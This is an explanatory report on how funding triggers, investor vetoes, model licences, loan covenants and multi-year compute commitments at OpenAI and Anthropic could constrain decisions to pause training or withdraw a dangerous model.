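Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the American securities regulator, includes the contract for the $35 billion. Amazon could buy the shares at any time before a listing. It had to buy whatever remained if OpenAI reached a milestone or listed its shares in the United States. That obligation would lapse at the end of 2028, or earlier if a separate agreement to develop and sell products together ended. The published copy omits the milestone and the details of two conditions for payment, one about the companies' commercial agreements and the other about unspecified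 events. Amazon could waive the conditions that protected it.

Unnamed sources said the milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The Information first reported their description two days before the companies signed, while they were still negotiating, and Republic World's *Amazon's $50 Billion OpenAI Investment May Depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) carried a Reuters account of it. Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." His remark is compatible with the sources' claim, because a contract that pays out when OpenAI reaches AGI doesn't stop at that point. GeekWire, however, took the remark as a sign that the claim was wrong.

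Either trigger could affect safety decisions. If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI would receive $35 billion for building the kind of system that many researchers consider most dangerous, and it would have a reason to claim success as early as possible. The listing trigger would make it expensive to delay going public, even if OpenAI wanted to avoid pressure from public shareholders while it dealt with a safety problem. Both incentives depend on OpenAI having to meet one of these conditions to get the money.

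Amazon paid the full $35 billion even though OpenAI had not gone public. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) reports that Amazon's quarterly filing of 31 July showed payments of $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after 30 June. Amazon did not explain why it had paid.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had met neither condition. Two outlets that relayed its article describe the second condition differently. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* calls it a major technical breakthrough in AI, while LiFO's *Amazon* calls it the presentation of an innovative product. This discrepancy is another reason not to treat the AGI milestone as established.

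Amazon didn't have to waive either trigger, because the triggers determined when it had to buy, and the contract had always let it buy sooner. It is not known whether Amazon waived one of the undisclosed conditions for payment or whether the two companies amended them.

According to the Financial Times' sources, as 张 relays them, Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after OpenAI renegotiated its cloud contract with Microsoft in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action because the Amazon deal might breach that contract. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) confirms that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to resell OpenAI's products, and that Amazon said the next day it would offer OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. On the sources' account, Amazon was really waiting for the right to sell OpenAI's technology. This fits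 the timing of the payments, since Amazon paid nothing towards the $35 billion before the second quarter, but the filings don't confirm it.

Amazon may have paid early mainly to support OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI had agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over eight years, and to use about two gigawatts of computing capacity built on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. More cash would help it do both. The share price doesn't explain the early payment, because the contract fixed it at about $687.69 a share, the same as in the February round. Amazon could have waited for a trigger and still paid that price, provided that its right to buy hadn't lapsed, even though by November new investors were valuing OpenAI at nearly one and a half times as much as in March. It would have lost nothing by waiting, and in the meantime it could have earned interest on the money and watched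 how OpenAI did.

Amazon's early payment of $35 billion made it easier for OpenAI to slow down later in the year. That amount covers almost ten months of operating losses at OpenAI's third-quarter rate. Amazon had paid all of it before the training pause in September. This meant the whole March round would cover nearly three years of losses at that rate rather than two, although SoftBank's last $10 billion wasn't due until 1 October. When OpenAI postponed its listing that autumn, the postponement didn't delay any of Amazon's money. If Amazon had waited for its conditions to be met, it would have delayed a payment more than twice as large as OpenAI's November round.

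### Payment for each new data centre

Some conditions tie funding directly to growth. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI deployed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. AI companies measure the size of data centres in gigawatts, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant. A letter of intent usually doesn't oblige the parties to complete the deal.

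Spread evenly, the investment came to $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had estimated that a gigawatt of AI data centres costs $50 billion to $60 billion, much of it for Nvidia's chips. At $50 billion, Nvidia's money would cover a fifth of the cost, and OpenAI would have to find the other $40 billion from customers, lenders or other investors.

A developer that hasn't yet ordered the next gigawatt can therefore stop building without running short of cash. It loses $10 billion of investment but avoids $50 billion of costs. The arrangement makes expansion cheaper, which should lead the developer to build more than it otherwise would, but it carries no penalty for stopping at this point.

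A developer that has already signed contracts for the data centre is in a much worse position. If it decides halfway through construction that its models are too dangerous to scale up, it may still owe most of the $50 billion, and Nvidia won't pay the $10 billion until the site is running. That gives the developer a strong reason to finish the site, and then a reason to use it for something that earns money.

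The developer could still collect Nvidia's money without training or releasing a dangerous model, as long as data centre construction continued. It could also use the new chips for safety work, such as monitoring its models. The funding condition conflicts most with safety if the developer wants to slow its overall growth, because it would then have less use for new capacity.

The two companies never turned the letter into a final contract. In February 2026, Nvidia instead agreed to put $30 billion into the same funding round as Amazon and SoftBank. Republic World reports that The Information's sources expected Nvidia and SoftBank each to pay in three instalments over the year. If so, Nvidia's payments would no longer depend on how many gigawatts OpenAI had opened.

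SoftBank's side of the round is better documented. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) sets out three payments of $10 billion, on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October, subject to customary closing conditions, and says a listing might bring the later dates forward. OpenAI could abandon a data centre or delay a model without missing any target in this schedule. But customary conditions often include a promise that nothing has seriously damaged the company's business, so a very long shutdown might have given SoftBank grounds to refuse payment.

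The last of these payments, $10 billion, was due on the day OpenAI resumed training after its September pause, but the matching dates are probably a coincidence. SoftBank had fixed the date in February, seven months before the pause, and its published terms don't require OpenAI to be training anything. An eleven-day pause is also very unlikely to count as serious damage to the business.

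## Vetoes, board seats and licences held by investors

An investor that has paid in full can still limit what a developer does next. Venture investors usually buy control rights, such as vetoes and board seats, along with their shares. Some strategic investors also get a licence to use the developer's technology.

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), an American trade body, publishes model contracts for venture deals. Its *Model Legal Documents* presents them as a starting point that favours neither investors nor founders. The contracts have blanks and optional clauses, so they indicate what investors commonly ask for but not what a particular company agreed to.

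### The standard control terms

A protective provision lets a class of investors veto listed decisions. Under the 2023 edition of NVCA's model charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, a company needs the consent of an agreed proportion of preferred shareholders before it can dissolve, merge, convert to another legal form, or amend its charter. It may also need their consent to issue shares that rank equal to or above the investors' shares, borrow more than a set amount, or change the size of the board. An optional phrase makes any of these acts done without consent "null and void ab initio", meaning that it never had legal effect. NVCA's lawyers added the phrase because a Delaware court had refused to cancel notes that a company issued in breach of an investor's veto, leaving the investor to seek damages.

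These vetoes cover a change of legal form, but the list doesn't mention releasing a model, pausing training or rewriting a safety policy. However, a developer that pauses and runs short of cash may have to borrow or sell new preferred shares. Its existing investors could veto either, which would give them a say in whether the company can pay for a pause that they had no power to block directly.

The model charter also treats an exclusive licence of substantially all the company's assets as a sale of the company. A developer might therefore need its investors' consent to license its technology exclusively to a government laboratory. The list of vetoes tends to grow as a company raises more money, according to Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet*, and later investors sometimes get separate vetoes.

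Board seats matter more for day-to-day safety decisions, because the board approves strategy and can dismiss the chief executive. Under the model charter, preferred shareholders elect some directors, common shareholders elect others, and the two groups elect the rest together. On a board with two investor directors, two founders and one independent director, the investors can replace a chief executive who keeps delaying model releases if the independent director votes with them.

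A separate model contract, the investors' rights agreement, lists decisions that require the approval of directors chosen by investors. These decisions include dismissing senior executives, leaving the company's current line of business, and licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business. A six-month delay would not normally count as leaving a line of business, but ceasing to sell general-purpose models might.

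NVCA notes that a director chosen by one investor still owes duties to the company and all its shareholders, while an investor using a shareholder veto can generally act solely in its own financial interest. An investor that wants to block a costly restructuring is therefore in a stronger legal position if its contract gives the veto to shareholders rather than to the director it chose.

The investors' rights agreement also gives larger investors information rights, which usually include regular accounts and the annual budget. Investors can use these rights to find out about a delay early and prepare for the next negotiation, but the rights alone don't allow them to block or compel anything.

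Redemption rights let investors make the company buy back their shares after a certain date. If that date fell during a long pause, the company might have to resume sales to raise the cash. This is probably a minor constraint for today's developers. Companies often leave out the redemption section, according to NVCA's notes, and Delaware law limits buybacks that a company can't afford.

Forced-sale clauses can lead to a much larger change, because a buyer could replace the board and rewrite the safety framework. The most common kind, called a drag-along, requires the remaining shareholders to accept a sale once an agreed majority has approved it. Founders with enough votes can block the sale, and some negotiate a veto over any sale.

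### How control moves when a company does badly

Kaplan and Strömberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, studied contracts supplied by 14 venture capital firms for 213 investments the firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. For each investment, the researchers recorded who would hold the votes, board seats and claims on the company's value, and how these would change if the company did well or badly.

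Investors had a majority of the votes in 53% of financing rounds if the managers met all their targets and earned all their promised shares. If the managers met none of the conditions, investors had a majority in 69% of rounds, and founders had one in only 12%, down from 24%. Some of this shift occurred because many founders lost shares if they left the company early, whatever its sales or profits.

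Boards were more evenly balanced. Investors had a majority of seats in 25% of rounds, founders in 14%, and neither side in the rest. If the company got into trouble, investors would have a majority in 36% of rounds.

The conditions could be specific. In one contract, the investors would get three more board seats if the company's net worth fell below a threshold. In another, they could force a sale if the company had not gone public within five years. A third let the founder veto a sale for three years, but only while revenue and pre-tax profit stayed above 80% of the business plan.

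Under that last condition, a founder could lose the veto by restricting the model for safety reasons. Suppose the plan calls for $100 million in revenue, and the founder blocks a dangerous use of the model that would have brought in $25 million. Revenue falls to $75 million, so the founder loses the veto. If the investors have enough votes, they can then sell the company to a buyer that allows the use. Nobody wrote the clause with safety in mind, and it applies whether the revenue was lost through incompetence or given up on purpose.

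Kaplan and Strömberg also found that investors gave up most of their special rights when a company did very well. In 95% of rounds, their preferred shares would automatically become ordinary ones under certain conditions, nearly always a stock-market listing at a high enough price. The median price required was three times what the investors had paid. A successful developer therefore has fewer contractual limits on slowing down than a struggling one, as well as more cash to do it.

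The study is good evidence that control often depends on performance, but it doesn't measure how often investors used their rights or whether managers hurried to avoid losing control. The sample came from venture firms that the researchers knew, so it was not random. The median round was $4.5 million, and an AI developer raising billions from competing investors can probably refuse many of these terms.

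### Whose interests directors must serve

Preferred and common shareholders can have sharply different interests when a company is worth about as much as the preferred shareholders' first claim on it. Suppose the preferred shareholders are entitled to the first $58 million from a sale, and a buyer offers $60 million. If the company stays independent, it has an even chance of being worth $120 million or $20 million later, for an average of $70 million, so waiting is better for the shareholders as a whole. But the preferred shareholders would get $58 million from a sale now and an average of $39 million from waiting, if they keep their first claim in both cases. The common shareholders would get $2 million now and an average of $31 million from waiting.

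*In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), a Delaware ruling, concerned a company sale that raised this conflict. Trados made translation software and had taken venture capital in 2000. Its revenue grew 25% in 2003, to $24.8 million, but it was still losing money. A director representing one investor told his partners that they could do little more than hope to recover part of their investment. The board dismissed the chief executive in 2004 and adopted a plan that paid managers for selling the company, even if common shareholders received nothing.

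Trados, where investors had chosen five of the seven directors, sold for $60 million in 2005. A payout plan for managers took $7.8 million and the preferred shareholders received the other $52.2 million, which left nothing for the common shareholders. Without the plan, the common shareholders would have received $2.1 million.

A common shareholder sued. Laster held that directors must try to increase the company's long-term value for the shareholders who receive whatever is left after everyone else's claims. Directors have to honour the preferred shareholders' contractual rights, but they don't have to make a special effort to ensure that those rights pay off. Because most of the directors had a conflict of interest, they had to prove that the sale was fair. They had not followed a fair process, but they won because Laster found that the common shares had been worth nothing before the sale.

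The ruling gives some protection to a board that wants to delay a model while investors press for a quick sale of the company. Directors can refuse to sell if they honestly believe the delay will make the company more valuable in the long run, perhaps by avoiding a disaster. The ruling helps them less if the delay would protect the public at the shareholders' expense, though directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to make that choice than directors of an ordinary corporation like Trados. Common shareholders may find the case discouraging, since the ruling came eight years after the sale and awarded them nothing.

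### What investors in AI developers actually hold

Amazon and Google own a large part of Anthropic but have very little formal control over it. Before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Amazon didn't disclose its percentage stake, and estimates ranged from the mid to high teens (Fortune, 2026). According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, an amended prospectus put Amazon's stake after the November listing at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%.

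Both companies hold non-voting Class N shares in Anthropic, so they can't vote for any of its directors. A trust elects the majority of the board, and ordinary shareholders elect the rest. According to NDTV Profit, if either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which carry one vote each.

Delaware law generally gives a class of shareholders, even a non-voting one, its own vote on a charter amendment that would damage that class's rights. Amazon has 33.9% of Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares and Google has 31.6%, so together they could probably block such an amendment. This would not let them stop Anthropic from withdrawing a model or pausing training.

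Anthropic also agreed limits on how much of it Amazon and Google can own. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.8% if it converted all its notes into shares, but it chose not to waive its ownership cap. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives the caps as 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. Amazon's cap is lower than its reported stake, so the two figures are presumably percentages of different totals.

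Amazon and Google can still influence Anthropic without votes or board seats. They supply much of its computing capacity under long contracts, and they could choose not to invest again. A list of shareholder rights would not show either kind of influence.

Microsoft had even less formal power over OpenAI's board when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. It had invested or committed about $13 billion but had no board seat. After Altman returned, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, which let it attend meetings and see confidential papers. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying it had confidence in the new board's direction. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were examining the partnership at the time, so Microsoft may also have wanted to look less like a controlling owner.

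Microsoft had much more influence over OpenAI's legal form. Press reports in 2025 said that OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and the two companies negotiated for months. OpenAI had a strong reason to settle before SoftBank's deadline. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company and a longer licence. This is the clearest case of an investor's consent limiting a strategic change at a leading AI developer. The contract is not public, so it is unclear whether Microsoft had a formal veto or only a claim on profits that OpenAI couldn't change without Microsoft's agreement.

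Investors in Thinking Machines accepted far weaker terms. The company, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. The Information reported that her vote on the board counted for one more than all the other directors' votes combined. The founding team's shares also carried 100 votes each, and the team had agreed to let Murati cast them. If the report is correct, investors can't outvote her on a pause or on a decision to release something dangerous.

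These terms are very different from those Kaplan and Strömberg found in the 1990s, probably because investors were competing for a small number of famous founders. But outsiders know little about what most private AI developers have agreed to. Journalists sometimes obtain a company's charter, as TIME did with Anthropic's incorporation documents in 2024. Investors' rights agreements, voting agreements and side letters usually stay private unless the company goes public or ends up in court. One of these could include a veto over changes to safety policy without the public knowing.

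### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

A licence lets its holder use a developer's technology for as long as the contract allows. It constrains the developer differently from a vote, because the holder can keep using the technology without having to persuade the board.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. The two companies have since changed the terms several times and have mostly described them in public summaries.

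| | 2019 to 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's right to use the technology | Technology developed before AGI | Models and products until 2032, including those developed after AGI; research methods until 2030 or verified AGI, whichever came first | Models and products until 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and had an exclusive licence to GPT-3 | Exclusive licence, and developers' access to the models sold only through Microsoft's cloud, until AGI | Non-exclusive licence; OpenAI can sell through any cloud |
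| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue, reportedly 20% | A share of revenue until a panel verifies AGI | A share of revenue until 2030, up to a total cap |
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an independent panel verifies it | No longer affects the payments |

Under the original arrangement, Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, which OpenAI defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide whether a system met that definition, so on paper it could withhold the company's most powerful technology from its largest investor.

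This protection may have been weaker than it looked. The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed to define AGI as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profit. A model could be extremely dangerous long before anyone expected it to earn that much. The exclusion would also not cover a model that fell short of AGI but could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

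The October 2025 agreement removed most of the protection. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products even after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the public summary did not define. A verified declaration of AGI would still have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist, so it was sensible to have an independent panel verify the declaration.

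OpenAI gained some freedom in return. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply new computing capacity, and OpenAI could develop some products with other companies. In April 2026 Microsoft also gave up exclusivity, and the revenue payments stopped depending on AGI. The change to the payments removed a reason for either company to distort its judgement of a model's capabilities. But Microsoft's licence still has years to run, and OpenAI can now sell its models through more companies. It needn't give them the same rights as Microsoft, though its ability to recall a model will depend on each company's contract.

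### Withdrawing a model from a partner

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it by switching off customers' access. But if a partner has a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run, the partner can still offer the model to its own customers from its own servers.

Suppose a developer discovers that its best model gives useful help with building a biological weapon, and immediately withdraws it. A partner that has a copy of the model and a licence until 2032 thinks a filter will solve the problem, and keeps selling access. The developer can ask the partner to stop, but may have no right to make it stop. The public is still exposed to most of the danger, and the developer loses sales to the partner. A developer that expects this has less reason to withdraw the model.

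The partner may well cooperate, because it could face lawsuits and a damaged reputation if the model caused harm, and it would want the developer's help in fixing the model. A contract can also give the developer a right to recall a model. To be useful in an emergency, the clause would have to state who decides that a model is dangerous and how quickly the partner must stop using it. It is unclear from the summaries of Microsoft's licence whether such a clause exists.

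During the crisis of November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reassured customers who depended on OpenAI's models that Microsoft had the rights, people and computing capacity to carry on even if OpenAI disappeared. Those rights and resources would also make it harder for OpenAI to withdraw a model from the market on its own.

A licence can also make a pause in training less effective. If the licence covers research methods as well as finished models, the partner may be able to continue the work that the developer has stopped. The October 2025 agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently, but set thresholds for computing power if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared.

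A licence can be hard to interpret when a developer shelves a model it had planned to release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The October 2025 terms treated models intended only for research or internal use as part of OpenAI's research, and Microsoft had shorter and narrower rights to that research than to other models. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.1 Astra now counts as research, or whether Microsoft ever received a copy. There is no public report that Microsoft tried to release it.

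### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft created a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for serious risks before either company released them. A joint board makes sense when two companies can deploy the same model, since a review at only one of them would leave the other free to deploy it.

In June 2024 The New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Kokotajlo said that the board learned of the test after reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

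Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, a company spokesman confirmed that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

OpenAI's directors may not have known about the breach either. The journalist Keach Hagey reported that an OpenAI employee asked a director about it as the director was leaving a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. If so, the nonprofit board meant to supervise OpenAI's safety decisions learned by chance that its main investor had already released the technology to the public.

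The tests were small, and there is no evidence that they caused serious harm. Microsoft was also trying to catch up with Google in search, which explains its haste better than its investment in OpenAI does. But Microsoft could run the tests only because the partnership had given it the model. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after about six months of safety work, some users in India had already tried an early version through Bing.

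## Debt and long-term computing contracts

A developer's banks, bondholders and cloud providers, unlike its shareholders, can demand payment on fixed dates, whether or not its next model is on sale.

A long-term computing contract can save a developer money while sales are good but reduce how long it could survive after withdrawing a model. Suppose two start-ups each have $12 million in cash and spend $1 million a month on staff. One rents chips by the day for $0.5 million a month, and the other has signed a three-year contract for the same chips at $0.4 million a month. Both then withdraw their only model for safety reasons and lose all their revenue. The first stops renting chips and can last twelve months. The second still owes $0.4 million a month for its chips, so it can last less than nine.

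### Loans, cloud contracts and suppliers' debt

Anthropic has borrowed from banks and bondholders. In 2025, according to insider.gr's *H Anthropic έκλεισε χρηματοδότηση 2,5 δισ. δολαρίων*, it arranged a $2.5 billion credit line that lets it borrow up to that limit, repay and borrow again. Its credit lines had grown to roughly $15 billion by the end of September 2026. thezvi notes that its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade. Loans and bonds usually come with covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will run its finances.

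Cloud contracts are a much larger obligation. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036. Mint's *Explained* describes a "true-up" clause that requires Anthropic to pay Amazon for any shortfall, so if it used only $80 billion of computing, it would still owe the other $30 billion. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract. Such a contract is in one way harsher than a loan, because a borrower receives cash that it can spend on something else.

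Some of the debt behind AI is owed by developers' suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and haven't been willing to provide all the capacity it wants, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Anthropic has therefore also turned to smaller cloud companies and former cryptocurrency miners. One former miner, TeraWulf, has leased it about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky for twenty years, as capefearadvisors found in TeraWulf's accounts. Amazon could let a customer pay six months late with little trouble, but the same delay may bankrupt a small company that has borrowed to build a data centre and relies on one tenant's rent to repay the loan.

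In October 2026 banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease it to Anthropic. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarises a Fortune article, if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom has to cover the gap between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If Anthropic defaulted with $10 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $4 billion, Broadcom would pay $3.25 billion and the lenders would lose $2.75 billion. Because a default could cost Broadcom up to about $43 billion, it has a strong reason to want Anthropic's sales to continue, and a reason to renegotiate if they don't.

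Anthropic can also postpone some of its chip rent. Under a deal from March 2026, it may cover up to $42 billion of lease payments by issuing convertible notes to Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the interest compounds instead of being paid in cash. The rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On $10 billion of notes, three years' interest would bring the debt to about $13.0 billion at 9% and $14.4 billion at 13%. If Anthropic misses the conditions, Broadcom may also be able to convert the notes at 85% of the market price, so that $85 of debt buys $100 worth of shares.

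Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. These clauses are close to a financial penalty for withdrawing a model, although that doesn't seem to be their purpose. They matter less while sales are growing quickly, because Anthropic could probably give up some revenue and still meet its targets.

### How a lender gains influence

Loan covenants often set a limit on a financial ratio. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion and promises to keep its debt below four times its annual earnings before interest, tax and certain accounting charges. It earns $3 billion by this measure, so its ratio is 3.3. The lender tests the ratio at the end of every quarter, using earnings from the previous twelve months.

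In August, the developer withdraws a model that gives too much help to hackers. By the September test, its annual earnings have fallen to $2.2 billion and its ratio of debt to earnings has risen to 4.5. The developer has made every payment on time, but it has broken the covenant. The lender can now refuse to lend more and demand its $10 billion back at once.

The lender probably won't force a solvent borrower into bankruptcy, because that is a poor way to recover money. It will more likely agree to overlook the breach in exchange for concessions such as a fee, a higher interest rate, or a limit on next year's spending. The developer has to accept or find another lender before the deadline. Within three months, a lender that had no say over the business may be reviewing its budget.

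Bonds tend to give their holders less influence of this kind. Many bond covenants apply only when the company does something new, such as borrowing more, so a fall in earnings alone doesn't breach them.

In *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, Chava and Roberts (2008) studied American companies whose loans required a minimum net worth or a minimum ratio of short-term assets to short-term debts. After a company breached one of these requirements, its quarterly investment fell by about 1% of its capital, or roughly 13% of its earlier level. Companies just below a minimum are much like those just above it, except that their lenders have new rights, so a sharp difference in investment between the two groups is good evidence of the lenders' influence.

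Breaches of financial covenants are also common. *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* (Nini, Smith and Sufi, 2012) examined the filings of American non-financial companies from 1996 to 2008. In any given year, between 10% and 20% of the companies reported a breach. After a breach, companies bought fewer businesses, invested less, reduced their debt and replaced their chief executives more often. Their profits and share prices improved on average, so lenders were not simply extracting money from weak companies.

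These results suggest that a lender with influence over an AI developer would slow its expansion. Lenders get the same repayment whether the next model is a moderate or a huge success, so they gain little from risky investments and might support a pause in expensive training. But they also want revenue to continue, so they might oppose withdrawing a profitable model from sale and press the developer to cut safety research that brings in no money.

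### Financial strain and safety in other industries

Studies of other industries mostly find that companies under financial strain are less safe. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared their profit margins with their later accident records. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, and the relationship was strongest among the smaller airlines in the group.

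Profitable airlines might simply have had better managers. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) addressed this problem by examining changes in companies' finances that had little to do with how well they were run, such as a 2004 tax change that let American companies bring foreign profits home at a low tax rate. Using government injury records for individual workplaces, the study found that injuries rose with debt and after losses of cash, and fell after companies received extra cash.

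In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt, and those closer to financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls tended to be more serious. The effect on quality may be larger than recalls indicate, since a company short of cash has a reason to delay a recall.

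AI developers face the same temptation. Cutting two weeks of testing saves money immediately, while any harm comes later, if at all. The direction of the findings is therefore fairly plausible for AI, but the size of the effect is much harder to infer from these studies. Regulators counted accidents at airlines, factories and carmakers and could punish the companies, and the accidents were frequent enough to measure. The worst AI accidents may be rare and far more severe. The studies also concern companies with little money to spare, whereas Anthropic had more than $100 billion in the bank.

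### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

The reported total of Anthropic's commitments rose from $518 billion to about $900 billion within six weeks, partly because the company signed more contracts and partly because news outlets counted different things.

The lower total, $518 billion, came from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported on 29 September that Anthropic would spend at least that amount with six partners, and that about 80% was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom came to $413.7 billion, about 80% of the total. Most of the rest was $84.5 billion for capacity from xAI, which Anthropic could largely cancel with 90 days' notice.

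By the time the prospectus became public on 26 October, the xAI arrangement had grown to $120.5 billion, and the Microsoft contract had grown from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also describes Anthropic Direct, a plan under which partners would build and manage data centres for Anthropic alone. The lease payments come to $125.2 billion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource* adds $50 billion for the cloud company Fluidstack and $41.3 billion for Lambda, also a cloud company. Adding all this to the September figure gives about $784 billion, if none of the contracts overlap.

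That is close to the roughly $800 billion that several outlets calculated at the time. The public filing left its total blank, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) points out, so reporters had to add up contracts themselves, including some spending that was possible but not certain. Forlini's total of $542 billion to $567 billion came from the same filing.

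In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic filled in the total it had left blank, reporting $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, of which $69.8 billion was due within twelve months. A further amendment on 10 November raised these figures to $900.9 billion and $70.7 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Nearly all of the commitments are for computing and infrastructure, and some run until 2045. This is the best published total because it comes from the company and uses a single definition.

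It is unclear how much of the $900.9 billion Anthropic could avoid paying. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* lists the $120.5 billion for SpaceX, which now owns xAI, among the non-cancellable deals. But according to capefearadvisors, SpaceX's prospectus said that either side could end an earlier version of the deal with 90 days' notice. The companies may have removed that right when they enlarged the deal, or the newspaper may have overstated the non-cancellable total.

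### How long Anthropic could keep paying

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal. It then raised $117.6 billion before fees from its listing and a concurrent private share sale (Anthropic, 2026), bringing the total to about $249 billion.

In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $0.57 billion, so its costs were about $17.5 billion. Computing and infrastructure took 58% of revenue, or $9.8 billion, and the other $7.7 billion of costs went to staff, sales and other expenses. At that rate, Anthropic would spend about $31 billion a year on those expenses, besides the $70.7 billion due on its commitments.

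The payments will probably grow as suppliers deliver more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that five of the largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once all the capacity is available. The table shows how many years the cash would last if payments stayed at $70.7 billion or rose to $103 billion after the first year.

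| Revenue | Cash before the listing, rising payments | Cash after the listing, level payments | Cash after the listing, rising payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 2.1 years |
| Half the third-quarter level | 1.6 years | 3.7 years | 2.8 years |
| Frozen at the third-quarter level | 2.5 years | 7.4 years | 4.3 years |

If revenue were frozen, Anthropic would take in $67.8 billion a year and spend about $101.5 billion, using up $34 billion in the first year. From the second year, the later instalments would add $32 billion a year, nearly doubling the shortfall to $66 billion and shortening the time Anthropic's money would last by three years. If revenue were zero, the same instalments would increase the shortfall by only about a third and shorten that time by about four months.

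Even with no sales, Anthropic could pay its bills for about two years, so it can afford a withdrawal of several months. The listing made a large difference to how long it could last.

The estimates leave out several possible savings. Without revenue, Anthropic would owe cloud companies no commission for selling its models, and it pays staff partly in shares, which uses no cash. It could also lay off staff. If the SpaceX deal is still cancellable, ending it would save up to $37 billion a year until 2029, more than half of the $66 billion shortfall in the frozen case.

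However, Anthropic would be in trouble well before its cash ran out. New lenders would charge more, Broadcom's interest rate would rise, and suppliers might demand payment in advance. Frozen revenue would also be a shock to a company that has planned for fast growth. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has already warned that it might need more financing sooner than it had expected.

### Pausing training and withdrawing a model

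A developer that pauses training can meet these payments much more easily than one that withdraws a model from sale, because its sales continue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use, and $2.38 billion on serving paying customers.

If Anthropic had paused all training, it could have earned money by using some of the idle chips to serve customers. Anthropic says that customers want more computing than it can supply, and it runs its chips as one shared pool for all kinds of work. Its revenue in that half-year was almost seven times what it spent on serving customers. Moving a tenth of the training capacity to serving customers might therefore have brought in as much as $4 billion, if there was enough unmet demand and the chips suited the work.

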